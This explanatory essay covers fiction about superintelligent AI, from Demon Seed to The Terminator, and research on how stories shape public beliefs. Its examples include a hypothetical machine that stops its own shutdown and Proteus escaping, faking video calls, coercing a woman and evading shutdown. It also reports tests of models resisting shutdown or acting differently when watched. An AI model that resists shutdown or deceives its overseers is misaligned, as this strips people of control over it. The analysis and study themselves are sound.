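# Fiction about superintelligent AI and public understanding of AI risk, from Demon Seed and The Terminator to 2026

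## What these stories depict and how a story can change a belief

Fiction about machines that turn against their makers is older than the electronic computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial servants kill nearly all of humanity. In later stories the machine was often a computer. One holds a woman captive in her own automated house in Dean Koontz's novel *Demon Seed* (1973), and another starts a nuclear war in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). Many people came across the idea of an uncontrollable machine in stories like these long before they heard a scientist discuss it. Researchers, campaigners and officials still disagree about whether that has helped or misled the public.

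Scientific discussion of superintelligent machines developed alongside the fiction. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would soon far exceed human intelligence. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that this point was so rarely made outside science fiction.

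### The basic terms

Good's machine is now called a superintelligence, meaning a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Including loss of control in the definition matters for fiction because most people survive in some of these stories. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer ends war by ruling everyone. Outside fiction, hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

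Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Much of the worry concerns goals that are harmless in themselves, because of a claim called instrumental convergence. It holds that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

Suppose a library gives a very capable machine one job, to catalogue every book in the building. The machine can predict the results of its actions, and it picks the ones that lead to more books catalogued. A librarian plans to switch it off on Friday, with half the shelves still to do. Because it can't catalogue books while it is off, the machine would pick a plan in which she never reaches the switch over one in which she does, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. The same reasoning applies if the job is to catalogue stars or tax returns, and extra computers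 and money would help with any of these jobs.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the conclusion, arguing that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody builds one in. The answer depends largely on whether real systems will pursue a goal persistently enough, and plan far enough ahead, to try to protect themselves. There is now some experimental evidence. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in June 2025 that in some test situations models disobeyed direct commands in order to avoid being shut down or replaced.

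### Four dangers that fiction blends

Some fictional machines hate people. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a war computer has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. The plot requires the computer to feel something like resentment. Of the four dangers, this one is furthest from the library example, in which the machine has no feelings about librarians.

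In other stories, a machine sees people as a threat. The most famous example is Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*. Such a machine would not need to bear people any ill will. The cataloguing machine's reason for guarding its switch would be enough to make it attack them, if it had the means. Films, however, tend to present the attack as the self-defence of a newly conscious being, which makes consciousness look like the cause of the disaster. The argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on the machine being conscious.

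Other stories depict machines that follow their instructions too literally. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have orders to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm. They take this to cover every small chance of injury, so they steer people away from all their pursuits and use medicine to make them content with the result. The story depicts a nearly pure example of an alignment failure, because the robots follow the wording of their orders, which leaves out most of what their maker wanted.

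The last kind of story depicts a weapon that works as designed. An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a killer robot, selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. In these stories the machine has no goals of its own and kills on the orders of its owner or whoever stole it. Better alignment would not prevent the deaths, since the weapon already does what its makers intend, but a treaty or better security against theft might.

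These distinctions matter because an answer to one danger doesn't address the others. A scientist who says that computers cannot hate has answered the fear of Ellison's war computer but not of Williamson's robots. A single work can also combine several dangers. Skynet starts out as a defence system, and a viewer might come away worried about armed robots, conscious computers, or a government that gave software control of its missiles.

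### Absorption in a story

Much of the research on how fiction persuades starts from Green and Brock (2000), *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. Narrative transportation means absorption in a story. The reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events, and the reader temporarily loses touch with facts that contradict them. Green and Brock suggested that this might change beliefs by making readers argue back less. The story may also feel more like something that happened to the reader than something the reader heard, and a reader who grows fond of a character may give that character's views more weight. Ordinary argument, by contrast, is supposed to persuade people by getting them to apply their own knowledge to a claim.

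To test this idea, Green and Brock had 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students then rated their absorption on fifteen items and answered questions about things the story implied but didn't state. The more absorbed half thought such stabbings were more common than the other half did, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index built from two eight-option questions. When Green and Brock pooled three experiments with this story, the more absorbed readers also favoured tighter restrictions on unsupervised outings for psychiatric patients and thought the world was less just.

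In a side study with 50 students, the beliefs they had reported five to nine weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed they became, which is evidence against the idea that people who already held these beliefs simply enjoyed the story more. The fourth experiment changed absorption directly. Students read a story about a starving boy and his dog, adrift on an iceberg, who refuse to kill each other. Some read it as they would for pleasure, while others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grade child. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the first group averaged 4.86 and the second 4.65, compared with 4.50 for people who had read a different story or none. Reading the story normally therefore raised the average by about a third of a point, and the distraction removed more than half of that increase.

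These shifts were small, and they were measured in undergraduates in the same sitting. The work has been influential because of its finding about labels. Green and Brock presented the mall story to some readers as a newspaper report and to others as magazine fiction, and the label made almost no difference to absorption or belief. Around a third of the readers in the first experiment could not say afterwards which label they had seen, which might have explained the result. In the iceberg experiment, though, readers had to confirm the label before they began, and fact and fiction still had equal effects. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, likewise studied 1,742 online readers and found no difference in reading behaviour between those told that a story was based on true events and those told that it was based on fictional ones.

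In a review of the field, Green and Appel (2024) write that a reader's chance of becoming absorbed in a story depends on the person and the situation as well as the text.

### Long exposure and vivid scenes

Cultivation theory, associated with the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross, holds that years of viewing gradually shift a person's picture of the world toward the one the media show. Repetition therefore matters much more in this theory than any single film, whereas transportation concerns one reader and one story. Later researchers proposed that cultivation might happen because people answer questions about the world from quick impressions and because they forget where those impressions came from.

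If cultivation applies to AI, viewers' beliefs would depend partly on what fiction repeatedly shows them. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier analysis which found that fiction tends to give AI characters a body and a gender, and to depict extremes of utopia or ruin. A heavy viewer would then see many androids and very little software that ranks job applications. The theory is hard to prove, however, because heavy and light viewers differ in other ways besides their viewing, and people who already fear machines may seek out films about them.

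A single vivid scene can also have an outsized effect. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A chrome skeleton with red eyes comes to mind more easily than a program that wrongly refuses someone a loan, though the loan refusal is a much more ordinary event. This habit can lead people to treat events in a story as observations of the real world, a mistake called fictional evidence in this report. A film scene is evidence of little beyond what a screenwriter expected to hold an audience.

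Some recent works blur the line between fiction and argument a little. A scenario story is a narrative with a realistic setting, written to present a forecast or an argument about real AI. Its writer wants readers to draw conclusions about the world, and a fair reader will judge the reasoning behind the events. The events are still invented, however closely they resemble the news.

### What readers leave behind

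*Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) notes that people generally keep fact and fiction apart, and would struggle to get through life if they didn't. Viewers of *The Terminator*, for example, don't come away believing that Los Angeles is in ruins. The paper proposes that memory has several ways of separating the two. A person can reason from the content (there are no unicorns), recall the source (that was in a novel), or have stored the memory with a direct link to the idea of fiction, though any of these can fail.

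Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, planted invented facts in short stories and found that these influenced readers' judgements about the real world, but also stayed partly separate from their real-world knowledge in memory. Houts (2021), in *Facts from Fiction*, describes a version of the method that later became standard. A character mentions having sailed across the Atlantic, "the largest ocean in the world". The reader does an unrelated puzzle, then takes a general-knowledge quiz, and is more likely to get the question about the largest ocean wrong.

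*Amazing Stories* (Horton, Rapp and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read realistic and unrealistic stories containing correct, false or neutral statements, and then took a quiz. Readers used less of the false information in their answers when it came from an unrealistic story. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, note that readers still used some of it, and suggest that a fantastic setting may help people to file what they read as fiction. They also observe that most research on persuasion by stories has used stories set in the present-day world, such as one about a murder at a mall. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply that research to stories like *The Terminator*.

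How reassuring Horton and colleagues' result is depends on which errors one expects a film to pass on. In Houts's experiment, subtly false statements turned up in readers' answers more often than outrageous ones. By analogy, a viewer will discard the time travel and the cyborgs but might well keep a background premise, such as that computers become dangerous when they become conscious. The quizzes also asked about oceans and planets, where readers often had a correct answer in memory to compete with the wrong one. Few people have such knowledge of superintelligence, and Nader and colleagues suggest that fiction has more influence where it is a person's main source of information.

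How realistic a story seems also depends on the audience and on what they are judging. *Stories in Action (2023)* lists five things that audiences may judge: whether the events could happen, whether they resemble the audience's own past experience, whether they seem to portray actual people or events, how convincing the production is, and whether the story is coherent. A film about a rogue computer could do badly on resemblance to past experience and very well on production and coherence. Computers that hold a conversation were outside nearly everyone's experience in 1984 and are now commonplace, so the same film may affect a viewer's beliefs differently today, but this is a guess that none of these experiments tested. Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found among 152 students that greater absorption in a story was associated with greater perceived realism, though this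 correlation cannot show whether realism draws people in or whether people who are drawn in stop noticing the flaws.

### Attention, belief and policy

Claims that a film "influenced the debate" can mean three different things. The film may have changed what people think about, an effect communication researchers call agenda-setting. It may have changed what they believe, such as how likely they think a machine revolt is. Or it may have changed which policies they support.

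Any of these can happen without the others. A person can think of Skynet every time AI comes up and still find the idea silly. Another may believe the danger is real but oppose a national ban because they think rival countries would carry on. A third may want autonomous weapons outlawed because no one would be held accountable for the deaths, without thinking about machines revolting. Nader and colleagues add that viewers can and do resist what they watch, and that when there is an effect, it is often unclear whether one film, a genre or films in general produced it.

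Even the classic experiments mix beliefs about facts with opinions about policy. Green and Brock's violence index measures readers' estimates of how often stabbings happen. Their index on psychiatric patients measures whether readers think patients should be allowed out by day and whether those with passes should go unsupervised. Green and Brock call both beliefs. Across the three mall experiments, the difference between more and less absorbed readers had stronger statistical support for the estimates of violence than for opinions about the rules. However, in the side study that tracked the same students over several weeks, absorption clearly predicted a change in opinions about the rules.

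## Demon Seed and the computers before it, 1920 to 1977

When Dean Koontz wrote *Demon Seed* in 1972, other writers had already used all four dangers. In Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the artificial workers come to resent people after a scientist makes some of them more human. The play is mainly about machines that hate, although governments also buy robots as soldiers, and those kill as ordered. Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) remains the purest case of instructions followed too literally. The American defence computer in Jones's *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970, has a similar fault. It is built to prevent war, and does so by joining up with its Soviet counterpart and threatening to fire nuclear missiles if people disobey. Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is almost entirely about hatred. HAL, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: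 A Space Odyssey* (1968), sees people as a threat and kills four of the five astronauts aboard after learning that two of them may disconnect it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same title, the cause is contradictory orders to report truthfully and to hide the purpose of the voyage, which makes HAL more like Williamson's robots.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Demon Seed* describes the 1977 film of Koontz's novel as another story of a supercomputer that refuses its instructions "in the time-honoured tradition". The setting was less traditional, since Koontz's computer takes control of a private house and the woman who lives there, whereas Colossus holds the world hostage and HAL controls a spacecraft.

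### How Proteus gets out

Donald Cammell's *Demon Seed* reached American cinemas in April 1977. Julie Christie plays Susan Harris, a child psychologist, and Fritz Weaver plays her husband Alex, who has spent eight years building a computer called Proteus IV with Defense Department money. Proteus is partly organic and programs itself. In its first 91 hours it finds a treatment for leukaemia, the disease that killed the couple's daughter. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2008), an AI researcher's comic series about film computers, singles out a manager who wants to know whether anyone is patenting the discovery.

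The sponsors also want metals from the ocean floor. When they set Proteus to work on this, it asks Alex why people need the metals and requests its own terminal so it can study human beings. Alex refuses. Proteus asks, "When are you going to let me out of this box?" Alex laughs and switches off the link, and Proteus switches it back on.

Alex and Susan are separating. Before moving out, Alex asked a colleague, Walter Gabler, to deactivate the terminal in his basement, but it still works. Frame Rated points out that this terminal is the computer's only connection to the outside world, so the escape depends more on the terminal having been left active than on the computer's intelligence.

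An older, simpler system named Alfred runs the house, including its locks, shutters, cameras and kitchen. Proteus takes control of Alfred and of everything Alex left in the basement, including a laboratory and a motorised wheelchair with a mechanical arm. It locks Susan in, uses the wheelchair to bring her downstairs and examines her against her will. When Gabler calls at the house, Proteus synthesises Susan's face and voice to tell him that all is well. According to the scene-by-scene account by Horror Guys, it also tells her friends and the people she has appointments with that she has gone on holiday. Gabler is suspicious and comes back. By then Proteus has built itself a body, a large folding polyhedron of metal triangles, and it uses this to crush him.

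Proteus wants Susan to bear its child. It has refused to help with the mining, which it calls a "rape of the Earth", and it expects its owners to shut it down. A child would carry its mind in a form that people would have to accept. Susan threatens to kill herself with a carving knife just as Amy, a young patient of hers, arrives at the front door. Proteus threatens to kill Amy, then shows Susan footage of the doorbell electrocuting the girl. Susan drops the knife, then learns that the footage is false and Amy is unharmed. In Pynadath's mock analysis, Proteus wins because it recognises that Susan is bluffing, and because its own record makes its threats believable.

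She gives in, and the pregnancy lasts 28 days. The sponsors discover that Proteus has been using a telescope array for its own purposes and order a shutdown, but Proteus destroys itself first. A creature in metal armour then comes out of the incubator. The armour covers a girl who looks like the couple's dead daughter, and she says "I'm alive" in the computer's voice.

Much of this plot fits instrumental convergence well. Whether Proteus wanted to protect the sea or cure more diseases, it would benefit from a terminal that nobody watches, visitors who go away and a successor that outlasts the shutdown. In TCM's *Demon Seed*, a pair of essays from the American film channel, Paul Sherman reads the child this way, as a means of keeping the computer's environmental views alive once its makers turn it off. But Cammell and his writers also give Proteus a longing to touch and feel. One of its first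 acts in the house is to turn a camera on Susan in the shower, which a machine that only wanted to catalogue books or save the oceans would have no reason to do.

Of the four dangers, Proteus most closely matches the machine that sees people as a threat, because it foresees a shutdown and acts to get round it. It doesn't hate people or take its orders too literally. It is also a simple alignment failure, since its sponsors wanted help with mining and it has other priorities. The film is more interesting than most because many viewers will agree with Proteus about the seabed. The same computer then imprisons a woman and says it would kill 10,000 children to see its own born, so its good judgement on one question doesn't show how it will behave on another.

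Pynadath jokes that the computer's real design flaw is its idealism, because a more pragmatic machine would have done the minimum its contract required while working on its own projects. Researchers now take that possibility seriously and test whether AI models behave differently when they appear to be watched.

### The novel and the rewrite

The exchange about the box takes place in a laboratory, where no scene in the novel is set. Moria Reviews' *Demon Seed (1977)* criticizes the film for adding the husband, the colleagues and the scenes in which Proteus is first active and rebellious to Koontz's book, which stays inside the house with only the woman and the computer. Those additions may weaken the story as horror, but they contain nearly everything in the film that resembles a discussion of AI risk: the request for access, the refusal and the shutdown order. The screenwriters, Robert Jaffe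 and Roger O. Hirson, probably deserve more credit for that than Koontz does.

Bantam published the novel as a paperback in June 1973. In it, Susan lives alone in an inherited mansion and has feared men since an uncle molested her in childhood. In an essay on technology and sexuality quoted in Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed*, Valerie Broege describes how Proteus takes over the computer that runs Susan's home. Proteus wants a son so that it can put its knowledge and personality into a body of flesh. The chapters alternate between Susan's point of view and Proteus's.

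Sexual violence is central to this version. The Bedlam Files' *Demon Seed Novel Movie and Rewrite*, a review that compares all three tellings, describes Proteus raping Susan with metal tendrils and using hypnosis to make her perform for it at night. She miscarries, and the computer makes her pregnant again, this time intending to use the child's body to have sex with her. Readers get both Susan's account of the assault and that of Proteus, which claims she took pleasure in it. Susan escapes, and Koontz closes with a general warning that people, busy with their quarrels over race and philosophy, "had ignored the much larger threat which had grown behind them", meaning the machine.

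The film is less explicit than the novel and gives Proteus something closer to a political programme. Christie's Susan has a profession, a failing marriage and a dead child. The plot still depends on a forced pregnancy, so the Bedlam Files reviewer overstates the change in saying that the screenwriters dropped the novel's sexual side altogether. The reviewer also thinks the change made Susan boring.

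When Berkley Books was preparing to reissue *Demon Seed* in 1997, Koontz reread it and found it "more a clever idea than it was a novel", with once cutting-edge technology that was now antique (Koontz, 2010, *DEMON SEED From the Author*). So he rewrote the whole book and added comedy, which the original had lacked. In the new version, Susan is a strong-willed designer of virtual reality games, and she is not raped. The machine still wants a child with her, but it works through a reanimated corpse named Shenk instead of tendrils.

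The machine, now called Adam Two, narrates all of the new version, as SFBook's *Demon Seed* notes with approval. It boasts about its intelligence and pines for the actress Winona Ryder, which The Bedlam Files takes as a failed satire on men's attitudes to women. Koontz spared Susan the assaults, but making the machine the only narrator also removed every chapter told from her point of view.

The moral changed too. In 1973 Koontz had called the machine a larger threat than people's quarrels with each other, but by 2010 he thought human ideologues were far more dangerous. He describes the machine as the ultimate intellectual, obsessed with one big idea, and compares it to utopians from Marx to Mao, but adds that it could never kill even a tiny fraction as many people as a human leading a utopian movement. The *Demon Seed* synopsis reproduced by Bookshare focuses less on people and again makes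 consciousness look like the source of the trouble. In it, the machine reproaches its makers for expecting it to become conscious without considering that it would then develop needs and emotions.

### One woman in a locked house

In every version of *Demon Seed*, the threat is to one woman. The film hints at a danger to everyone, since Proteus expects its child to supersede computers and change the world, but it focuses on her imprisonment. Much of the criticism since has therefore been about sex and power more than AI.

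Critics disagree about what to call the film's central event. Sherman writes that there is "no literal rape" in the film, though he calls the scene in which the machine ties Susan down and examines her the equivalent of rape. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the computer rapes her. The encyclopedia's description is more accurate, because Susan submits only after Proteus has threatened to kill a child and to interfere with her brain. Some descriptions still use romantic language. TCM's one-line summary has the computer falling in love with its creator's wife, and Broege writes that it falls in love with Susan and that she doesn't return the feeling.

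In *The tradwife-ghost in the machine*, part of a study of kitchens and gender in horror, Isaacson (2025) reads the film as the story of a "liberated woman" whose own appliances force her back into the role of traditional homemaker, or tradwife. She thinks Cammell treats Susan's suffering with sympathy but lets the spectacle of the technology overshadow it.

Critics also disagree about the camera. *Demon Seed (1977)*, a commentary on surveillance and computers in film, observes that viewers see the shower scene through the machine's cameras, which invites them to share its voyeurism, and finds the same device in the film of *Colossus*. Kimberly Lindbergs, in the other TCM essay, defends Cammell, arguing that much of the violence takes place off screen and that his subject is the ethics of science in a field run by men. Both claims can be true, since a director can keep violence off screen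 and still film a woman as an object to look at. Gary Arnold of the *Washington Post* had complained in 1977 that Cammell missed the chance to make a parable about the battle of the sexes.

Some critics focus on the child rather than Susan. Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Film)* reproduces a passage in which Stephen Bissette groups Susan with the mothers in horror films about monstrous children, whose plots treat the mother as expendable. The final scene supports him, since Alex cradles the girl while Susan, who wanted to destroy the incubator a few minutes earlier, looks on.

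McKenzie's *Enter the Blue Void* focuses more on the moral comparison between people and machines. Proteus found its leukaemia cure by experimenting on apes, and its owners would kill thousands of sea creatures for ore. McKenzie asks whether a more intelligent computer may use people for its own ends if people may use less intelligent animals for theirs. She also notes that Cammell gives the computer the same bright blue he uses for Susan and Amy, the two most emotional characters, and concludes that viewers are meant to see its acts as driven by feeling. The argument about animals is serious, and it doesn't depend on the machine having feelings. It is less comfortable as a reading of the film, because it compares the rape of a woman to the killing of sea creatures for mining.

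Screen Slate's 2022 review of *Demon Seed*, by contrast, largely sets the artificial intelligence aside. Its reviewer sees a warning about technology that is sold as liberating and protective but that men use to control and abuse women, and finds the premise close to real life apart from the cyborg baby. By 2018, workers at American domestic-violence helplines were describing abusers who used internet-connected locks, thermostats and cameras to frighten their partners. On this reading, the danger is closer to that of a weapon that works as designed. The house obeys whoever controls it, so a better-aligned computer would not help a woman whose husband held the password.

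### Reception and influence

Reviewers were divided. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* called the film "gadget-happy American moviemaking at its most ponderously silly", while *Variety* praised the performances and direction and found the screenplay "most credible". Scott Macrae of the *Vancouver Sun* began his review by reporting that the newspaper's computer had just lost every story in its system, and said no one there would have trouble relating to the premise.

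Koontz recalls that some critics thought it ridiculous for even an AI pioneer to have a computer at home. Apple began selling the Apple II, one of the first successful home computers, that June. So part of the audience in April may have found the computerized house nearly as implausible as the pregnancy. If Horton and colleagues' result also holds for films, that implausibility would have made *Demon Seed* less persuasive.

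The film did poorly at the box office, with takings usually cited as $2 million. At a little over two dollars a ticket, that is about 900,000 admissions, or perhaps twice as many if the figure covers only the studio's share. Koontz blames the studio, which he says decided late that science fiction never made money, cut the advertising and sold the film on sex. The slogans TCM quotes include "Never was a woman violated as profanely." *Star Wars* opened within two months and drew away what attention remained.

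The novel did better. Koontz says that it sold nearly two million copies worldwide in a year because of the film, so the novel, which is far more violent, may have had as many readers as the film had viewers in cinemas. Home video added to the film's audience from the mid-1980s. But these numbers are small compared with those for *2001*, one of the most popular films of its year, and *Demon Seed* alone seems unlikely to have changed what the public thought about computers. According to cultivation theory, it could have had a modest effect by repeating a picture that viewers had already seen in HAL and Colossus.

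Few people saw *Demon Seed*, but it may have influenced later films. Christine Cornea, in a 2007 book on science fiction cinema that Collecting Koontz quotes, calls it formative for many later films about women in science fiction, and sees traces of it in *Hardware* (1990), where a military robot attacks a woman in her home. Frame Rated treats it as an early example of a cliché, the smart home gone mad. Neither quotes a director who credits the film, and film-makers could have thought of a murderous house independently. Any influence seems to have been mostly on stories about women and machines, with little sign of it in scientific or political argument about AI.

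Lindbergs calls the film "remarkably prophetic". Cammell did depict a fake video call decades before software could produce one, along with a connected home that turns on its occupant. But a film can anticipate a worry without causing it. Showing that *Demon Seed* caused later concern would require evidence such as researchers who credit it, or viewers who mention it when asked what they fear from AI. The chronology doesn't support a causal link either, since Good's warning came eight years before the novel.

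The line about the box resembles what researchers still call the AI-box problem, but that is a weak reason to trace the phrase to Proteus. In 2002 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began staging typed conversations to find out whether a confined AI could talk a human guard into releasing it. Proteus asks Alex once, fails to persuade him and leaves through a terminal that someone forgot to disconnect, so its escape doesn't depend on persuasion.

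Some viewers did remember the line. One of the two reviewers at Horror Guys writes that it has stuck with him since he saw the film on its release, and suggests that the film may serve as a cautionary tale now that people are developing AI for real. His colleague, who was ten at the time, jokes that the film shows why Amazon's Alexa should stay inside its little tube. Both wrote long after voice assistants had become ordinary, so it is hard to tell how much of the warning they took from the film in 1977 and how much they read into it later. Koontz says that since the rewrite appeared, producers have approached him about once a year for the film rights because they think the premise is more timely than it was in 1977.

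## The Terminator and the military computer, 1983 to 1999

*Demon Seed* had a small audience in cinemas. John Badham's *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, took almost $80 million in the United States and Canada, or about 25 million tickets at 1983 prices. President Reagan saw it on its second night, and many writers credit it with the first White House directive on computer security. *The Terminator* came out the next year and sold fewer than half as many tickets in those countries. It had no such effect on policy, but it supplied the image people still use when they talk about dangerous AI.

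### A machine that plays to win

*WarGames* begins with a drill in which Air Force officers in missile silos receive what looks like a genuine order to launch, and many of them won't turn their keys. Engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, decide that people are too unreliable to control the launch. They give control to a computer called WOPR, which runs simulated wars all day and learns from them.

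In WarGames (1983), a Seattle schoolboy named David Lightman is looking for unreleased computer games. He has his computer dial telephone numbers in a Californian town and accidentally reaches WOPR, a military computer. He guesses the password, which is the name of its designer's dead son, chooses Global Thermonuclear War from a list and plays the Soviet side. When he loses the connection, WOPR keeps playing and fills NORAD's screens with Soviet bombers and submarines that don't exist. After the officers decide not to retaliate, it starts working out the launch codes itself. Nobody dares unplug it, because the missiles would fire if it shut down. David and the designer stop it by having it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

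WOPR's makers told it to win wars, and it can't tell a simulated war from a real one. It doesn't act out of hatred or self-defense, which puts it closer to Williamson's robots than to HAL. The real NORAD had already had a milder version of this problem in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live warning system and screens showed a mass Soviet attack for several minutes.

Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that the film's message was to keep humans in the loop on nuclear weapons. He recalls that James Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, loved this message and complained that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take people out of the loop to speed things up.

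### The president's question

Lasker's parents often had the Reagans to dinner when he was a boy, and he arranged the presidential screening through Nancy Reagan's office. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (White House, 1983) confirms that the couple watched "War Games" at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that everyone sat in silence afterwards until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor replied that it could, because he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring-pull from a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone.

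Reagan asked the better-known question four days later, at a White House meeting about arms talks. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes how he put down his index cards and told 16 members of Congress the plot of *WarGames*, while some of them hid their smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the country's most senior officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey replied, "the problem is much worse than you think." By Kaplan's account, the question led to fifteen months of memos and studies, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

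Some parts of this story are better documented than others. The White House diary shows that Reagan met congressional leaders of both parties from 10:11 to 10:55 a.m. on 8 June to discuss an economic summit and the revised American position in the arms talks, but it doesn't record what anyone said. Kaplan, a journalist, drew on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, and Weinberg also remembers that the president brought the film up with congressmen. The screening and the meeting are therefore certain, and Reagan very likely asked the question. Vessey's reply is an anecdote, a good line that people recalled long afterwards.

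The link between the question and the directive is the weakest part. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft from September of that year, has a CIA cover sheet with the subject line "Revision of PD/NSC-24". PD/NSC-24 was President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite it. The group first met on 29 August, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Neither the September draft nor the cover sheet mentions a film.

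One detail in the sheet is in Kaplan's favour. Its writer warned that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy and that the NSA's new role was controversial. A president's worry about hackers could explain why a policy about telephones and radio now covered computers. But the finished directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a more ordinary reason: the distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing. Officials would probably have updated the 1977 policy sooner or later without *WarGames*. The film may have hurried them, and it drew the president's attention to concerns about computers that others already had.

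Some of those people had worried for a long time. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, warned that once many users could reach a computer over a network, a skilled intruder could too. When Lasker and Parkes later asked him whether a boy could really telephone his way into NORAD, Ware said he could, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer to Reagan's question, was an old friend of Ware's and already knew the warning behind the film. Kaplan names Latham as the directive's main author. David Kirby, a social scientist interviewed by MEL Magazine, calls it "The WarGames Effect" when scientists use films to frighten people into supporting a cause.

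### The half of the film that officials acted on

NSDD-145 is about eavesdropping and break-ins. It describes computers and telecommunications as "highly susceptible to interception" and says that foreign nations extensively use the technology for exploiting them, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. *WarGames* features both a boy who gets into a military computer and a military computer that has the power to start a war. The directive deals only with the first problem, the one that an office was ready to handle and that officials could order a remedy for. It does not address whether a computer should control nuclear missiles.

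The directive gave the NSA's director wide powers over government systems but told the government only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. Kaplan overstates its reach in writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including business and personal ones. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas still objected to a secret decree that gave an intelligence agency a role at home, and Congress passed his bill to override it. At least part of the organization set up under the directive was operating two years later, since the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) is the second in a numbered series of policies under NSDD-145. MEL Magazine therefore goes too far when it says that privacy concerns kept the directive's committee from ever forming.

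The film's influence is clearer in Congress. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, lawmakers watched clips from it at hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking. Congress passed the first such federal law in 1984 and the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. News events added to the film's influence. In the summer of 1983, the press widely covered the 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In April 1984, a House subcommittee published a report on computer security, which the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, cited in its 1985 testimony about NSDD-145.

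The communication scholar Stephanie Schulte calls the reception of *WarGames* a "media panic". In a passage quoted in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film and computer games, she writes that every major American news organization asked officials whether the plot could happen. This is a nearly pure case of agenda-setting, because the film made reporters and politicians ask about a danger that specialists had already described.

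There is much less evidence that *WarGames* changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons. Weinberg thinks it reinforced Reagan's wish to be rid of them, but he denies that films shaped the president's nuclear or Soviet policy. Reagan also had better sources than films. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes what amounted to an accelerated course in command and control in November 1981, including a flight on the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for Lightman, told MEL Magazine that the film's real legacy was to get weapons systems offline and more humans into the loop. He offered no evidence for this, and NSDD-145 ordered neither change.

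### The world The Terminator came out in

The Reagan Library's published list of films the Reagans watched at the White House and Camp David includes *Short Circuit* (1986), a comedy about a likeable military robot, but not *The Terminator*.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* opened on 26 October 1984. The year before, in March, Reagan had proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which the press soon called Star Wars. That November, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City. Between the two, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. It expected to spend $600 million on the programme in the first five years. It wanted a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help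 admirals manage battles at sea. DARPA also wrote in the plan that defence against nuclear missiles would have to be so fast that people would probably need to rely almost completely on automated systems.

A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, attacked this plan. Its members argued that software on such a scale always contains errors, that nobody could test it under the conditions of a real nuclear war, and that it would be least reliable in the surprising situations that matter most. They were worried about faulty machines, while the computer in Cameron's film is frighteningly competent. But the critics and the film were both concerned with the decision to let a computer act because people are too slow.

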